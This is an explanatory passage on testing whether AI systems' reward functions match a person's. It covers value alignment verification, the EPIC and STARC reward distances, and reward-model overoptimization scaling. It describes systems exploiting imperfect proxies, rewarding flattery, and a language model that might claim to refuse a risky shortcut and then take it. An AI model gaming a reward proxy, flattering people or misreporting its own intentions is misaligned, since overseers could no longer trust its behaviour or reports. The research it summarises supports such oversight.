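An estimate of a person's reward function can also be used to test a finished system, without changing how the system learns or decides. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a driving test. The test should be short, work for any system, and pass only systems that would act as the person wants. The tester needs a reward function to mark the answers, so the test can be no more accurate than that function.

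### What a system has to do to pass

Brown and colleagues require that a system lose little value by the person's standards, wherever it starts. Suppose the person's reward function is R, and V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted. A system with policy π is ε-value aligned with this person if, in every state s,

V(s) under the best policy − V(s) under π ≤ ε.

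The left side is the regret. If R is measured in minutes and ε is 5, the person never loses more than the equivalent of five minutes because of the system, whatever situation it starts from. When ε is 0, every action must be one of the best available.

Checking this directly would require working out each system's behaviour in every state. It is easier to identify which reward functions an acceptable system could have. A reward function R′ qualifies if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. Requiring this of every policy excludes the reward function that is zero everywhere, since all policies are optimal under it, including those that are not optimal under R.

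If rewards are weighted sums of features, each pair of a right and a wrong action gives a condition on the system's weights w:

w · (expected features after the right action − expected features after the wrong one) > 0.

Many of these conditions follow from others, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find and remove the redundant ones. The remaining conditions become the test questions.

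### Two questions about speed and risk

Suppose a woman wants a system to plan her journeys, and one unit of accident risk is as bad for her as three extra minutes of travel. The test has two questions:

1. Would you accept one more unit of risk to save 4 minutes?
2. Would you accept one more unit of risk to save 2 minutes?

She would say yes to the first and no to the second. Let m be the value the system puts on saving a minute and k the value it puts on avoiding a unit of risk. The right answers require 2m < k < 4m, so m must be positive and the ratio k/m must be between 2 and 4. A system therefore fails the test if it puts a positive value on delays, or no value on either saving time or avoiding risk.

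If her routes only involve trades at 2 or 4 minutes per unit of risk, every system that passes will choose exactly as she would. But if a new road saves 2.5 minutes for one unit of risk, a system with a ratio of 2.2 would take it, and she would lose the equivalent of half a minute. For any trade, she loses less than one minute per unit of risk when a system that passes makes a mistake, so the test still verifies approximate alignment.

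The number of questions a test needs depends on what the tester can ask. If the tester can read the system's weights, checking them once is enough. If the system can report its reward for individual states, the tester needs to ask about at most as many states as there are features. Comparisons between courses of action, as in the example, also work. But Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment. A system that chose at random between a right and a wrong action would get ten questions in a row right about once in 1,024 attempts.

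### Results in grids and in traffic

One of the gridworlds is an island where reaching the goal adds 50 points, each ordinary square subtracts 1 and each water square subtracts 50. Two comparisons are enough to verify any rational system there. The system must prefer reaching the goal to wandering over ordinary squares, and prefer crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

Brown and colleagues then tested 50 misaligned systems on random grids of different sizes. The tests that used the system's weights or its answers to comparisons made no mistakes. Tests that checked only what the system would do in selected states sometimes passed a misaligned one. The most accurate of these checked every step along a few informative routes. The simplest covered all states where the choice of action matters a lot, and it needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward function became no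 more complex.

The driving experiment is closer to practice because the tester can't write down the reward function. A simulated person compares pairs of short drives, and a program estimates the person's weights from the answers. The program discards comparisons where the estimated difference in value is below ε, since an acceptable system might answer those differently, and then removes redundant ones. The best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

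In a pilot study using the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The researchers judged whether each candidate was truly aligned by looking at one drive produced by its reward function and deciding whether the drive seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", because a reward function can produce a sensible drive and still go wrong in situations the drive never reaches. Some of the 28 percent counted as errors may therefore be mistakes in the researchers' judgments. The 72 percent is also the best result over many values of ε, so a tester who had to choose ε in advance would probably do worse.

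The proofs assume that the system acts rationally on some reward function and that its answers come from the same function. This is a strong assumption for a language model, which might answer that it would refuse a risky shortcut and then take it.

These tests also assume that the system's reward depends on the same features as the person's. Suppose a journey planner gives minutes and risk the right relative weights but also gets a small reward for every billboard along the route. If no test question involves billboards, the planner passes. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be complex, that robots can learn to detect when their features don't explain a person's behavior, and that an approximate test is still useful. This helps when the person cares about a feature the system lacks, but the tester still has to think to ask about any feature that affects only the system's reward.

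### An error in the reference

Now suppose that the estimate was wrong, and a unit of risk is really as bad for the woman as five minutes.

| System's ratio | Accepts risk to save 4 minutes | Accepts risk to save 2 minutes | Result | Her true loss on the 4-minute trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Fail | 1 minute |
| 3 | Yes | No | Pass | 1 minute |
| 5 | No | No | Fail | None |

Every system that passes accepts the 4-minute trade, which is bad for her, and a system that served her perfectly would fail. More precise questions, such as ones about 3.1 and 2.9 minutes, would make this worse because only systems whose ratio is very close to the wrong one would pass.

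We can limit the damage if we know how large the error is. Let the reference differ from the true reward by at most d at any step, and let γ be the discount. Over a whole course of action, the differences add up to at most

d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ).

The reference can overrate the system's policy by this much and underrate the best policy by the same amount. Therefore

true regret ≤ regret measured by the reference + 2d/(1 − γ).

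Brown and colleagues prove a version of this in which the second reward function is the system's own.

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, the maximum discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An error of 0.1 per step in the reference can add as much as 20 points of regret, a fifth of the range. This worst case occurs, for example, if the system must choose one of two states and stay there, the states are truly worth 0.6 and 0.4 per step, and the reference rates both at 0.5. A system that picks the worse state has no regret under the reference, but its true regret is 0.2/0.01 = 20.

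The bound is often too pessimistic, because an error that is the same in every state does no harm. A bigger problem is that d is the largest error in any state. If the reference leaves out something that matters a lot in one rare situation, d is large and the guarantee is worthless, even if the reference is accurate everywhere else. We also can't calculate d for a real person, because that would require the true reward.

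Brown and colleagues use the same reasoning to design a test that covers every environment with the same states and rewards. The tester builds two artificial environments. In each state, the system can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. Health economists call this kind of choice a standard gamble. If a state is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system should refuse a 0.55 chance of the best state in the first environment and accept a 0.65 chance in the second. A system that answers correctly in every state has a reward function within 0.05 of the reference, so its regret is at most 10 when γ is 0.99. If the reference may also be off by 0.05, the errors can add up and the limit rises to 20. Brown and colleagues describe this as a test with two questions, but each question requires the system to give its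 complete policy.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

The largest difference at any step is a poor measure of how far apart two reward functions are, because it can be large even when the same policy is best under both. This can happen when one function doubles all the rewards of the other, or when it adds a kind of bonus called potential shaping. For example, suppose we pay a delivery driver $5 for every block they get closer to their destination and charge them $5 for every block they move away. All trips with the same start and end then earn the same total bonus, so the best route doesn't change. In general, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state.

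Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove both kinds of difference before comparing. Their measure is called EPIC. It first replaces the reward for each move by

R(s,a,s′) + γ·(average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − γ·(average reward for any move).

If shaping lowers the reward for every move out of s, the third term falls by the same amount and cancels it. The second term does the same for s′, and the last removes any constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions, which doesn't depend on their scale, and converts it into a distance:

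√((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for exact opposites.

A single choice of route involves no reward shaping, so we can calculate the distance between the woman's estimated and true preferences directly. If minutes and units of risk vary independently and by equal amounts across routes, the correlation between ratios of 3 and 5 is (1 + 3 × 5)/√(10 × 26), or 0.992. The distance is 0.06, which is small, but the two ratios still lead to different answers about the 4-minute trade. A small distance only limits how much she loses from such disagreements.

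Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising one reward function when another is correct is at most proportional to the EPIC distance between them, even in environments with different transition dynamics. This is an advantage over watching a system in one environment, where a wrong preference may not show. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but a system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system correctly chooses A when A is available, but otherwise it chooses C, the user's least preferred option, over B.

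The limit also depends on which moves the comparison uses. Gleave and colleagues compared several learned reward functions with the true one in a maze, using three sets of moves. They also designed a reward function called Mirage to make their method give a misleading result. Mirage matches the true reward function except near a spot behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

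| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

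(Higher returns, measured by the true reward, are better.)

For the learned reward functions, a small distance predicted good behaviour. Training on Mirage produced very bad behaviour, even though its distance was smaller than that of any learned reward function when measured on random moves or on expert moves. This happened because those moves hardly ever reach the spot behind the wall. Only measuring on the mixture revealed the problem. A tester who doesn't know about that spot can't be sure that the chosen moves will cover it.

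*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani et al., 2023) criticises EPIC for measuring regret against the size of the numbers in the reward function. Those numbers can be large even when all policies have nearly the same value, in which case a small EPIC distance does not rule out the worst policy. The paper proposes measures that judge regret against the gap in value between the best and worst policies. One of them replaces the reward for each action with how much better or worse it is to take that action and then follow a fixed policy than to follow that policy from the start. It then rescales both reward functions to the same size and takes the difference.

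This also removes a difference that EPIC keeps, namely how an action's average reward is divided between its possible outcomes. If an action leads to one of two states at random, only the average reward matters for choosing it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the STARC distance between two reward functions is small, switching to any policy that one rates at least as highly can't lose much reward under the other. They also prove that some such switch does lose a lot when the distance is large. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses these two guarantees as requirements, and points out that under any measure that satisfies both, two reward functions are equivalent exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

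In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. However, STARC distances depend on how the environment works, so two reward functions that are equivalent in one city may not be in another. This is a drawback for an estimated reward function, which is useful mainly because it still applies in new situations. STARC distances are also hard to estimate in continuous environments. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions and 1.71 between exact opposites. These estimates were good enough to rank several candidates correctly, but not to certify any of them.

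### Optimising against a stand-in for people

These guarantees compare a learned reward function with the true one, which we never have for people. As a partial solution for benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a good stand-in on a large set of human data and comparing other reward functions with it. If a system's reward function is within 0.10 of the stand-in, and the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward function, then the system's reward function is within 0.15 of the true one.

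Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimises an imperfect reward model. They used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, or by training the language model on the proxy's scores with reinforcement learning. At each stage of optimisation, they used the gold model's scores to measure the quality of the answers.

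The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score continued to rise. Let x be the square root of the divergence from the original language model, which measures how far optimisation has gone. The gold scores followed two simple curves:

- Best of n answers: x·(α − β·x)
- Reinforcement learning: x·(α − β·ln x)

The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they disappear. For illustration, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n selection. The score peaks at 1.25 when x is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the score falls to 1.16. The researchers chose the first curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

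Larger proxies had a smaller β, so people could optimise against them further before the gold score fell. More data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score did not start to fall any sooner. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

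If the proxy's errors were only normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy scoring answers unlike those in its training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy rewards length even when answers become far too long.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they argue, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

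√(the smaller of ln M and K).

The reason is that optimisation resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of draws. By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by only 40 percent. The rule also implies that developers should let the system move further from the original model as they collect more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

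To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The rule explained between 95 and 99 percent of the variation in peak gold scores, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for very slow growth. They found each peak from the gold scores, which nobody has for real people, and left tests with human preferences to future work.

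Benchmarks for reward models usually measure how often a model agrees with people about pairs of answers it hasn't seen, which is an easier test. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that this is informative: reward models with the same error on new comparisons were about equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. But Skalse and colleagues point out that a test set only measures a reward model's accuracy on answers like those in the set. Optimisation produces different answers, so a high benchmark score can't show how much optimisation is safe.

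### When the reference shares the system's mistakes

In these experiments the gold model is right by definition, but a reference built from human data can be wrong, and a system that learned from the same data may be wrong in the same way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann on how fundamental that problem is. They also warn that, because reward models resemble one another, the results may not carry over to real feedback.

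Suppose raters like flattery, and two reward models learn from their ratings. Each model's score for an answer is the true quality plus an error from flattery, which both models share, plus a smaller error of its own. Let all three vary in a bell curve around 0, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.25. We train a system on the first model and look at answers that this model scores at 3:

| Judge | Average score for these answers |
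|---|---|
| The system's own reward model | 3.0 |
| A reference trained on the same ratings | 2.7 |
| A reference with equally large but independent errors | 1.3 |
| True quality | 1.3 |

The reference trained on the same ratings seems to confirm nearly all of the score, although less than half of it is real. The independent reference is no more accurate about any single answer, but its errors average out because they are unrelated to how the system chose these answers. A reference with independent errors can therefore be more useful for checking a system than one with smaller errors.

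Independence is hard to get because new raters would remove the old raters' quirks but not the liking for flattery that most people share. Gleave and colleagues suggest training reward models with different methods or data and trusting the result most of them give. This is reasonable if the methods fail in different ways. But methods that assume noisy rationality will all give the result that the man with the video game wants to stay up, and their agreement would only reflect that shared assumption.

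Another option is to collect fresh ratings as the system changes and train a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues calculate that with k rounds of reinforcement learning, the final gold score should increase by β·x·ln k if each round behaves like the first. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. Fresh ratings correct the proxy's mistakes about unfamiliar answers, but they don't correct for flattery, because the raters still enjoy it.

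A better check uses evidence that the suspected cause of the error can't affect. To test for flattery, we could count factual errors or have experts judge the answers without knowing what the asker believes. To test an estimate based on what the man does at midnight, we could use the plans he makes in the afternoon. If the two kinds of evidence conflict, we still need a normative assumption to choose between them, but we at least know where the reference is unreliable.

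When two estimates of a person's reward function disagree, we can still test an AI system with questions for which both imply the same answer. Suppose the woman's driving suggests that a unit of risk is as bad for her as 3 minutes of travel, and her answers to questions about the same roads suggest 5. Both estimates imply that she would refuse a unit of risk to save 2 minutes and accept it to save 6. If we test a system with only those two questions, it will pass if it treats a unit of risk as equivalent to anything between 2 and 6 minutes. The test can't distinguish a system that uses 3 minutes from one that uses 5, but systems that ignore risk or will do almost anything to avoid it will still fail. Both estimates may also be too low, because she may not realise how dangerous the faster roads are. We can check this by showing her the accident figures and asking again.
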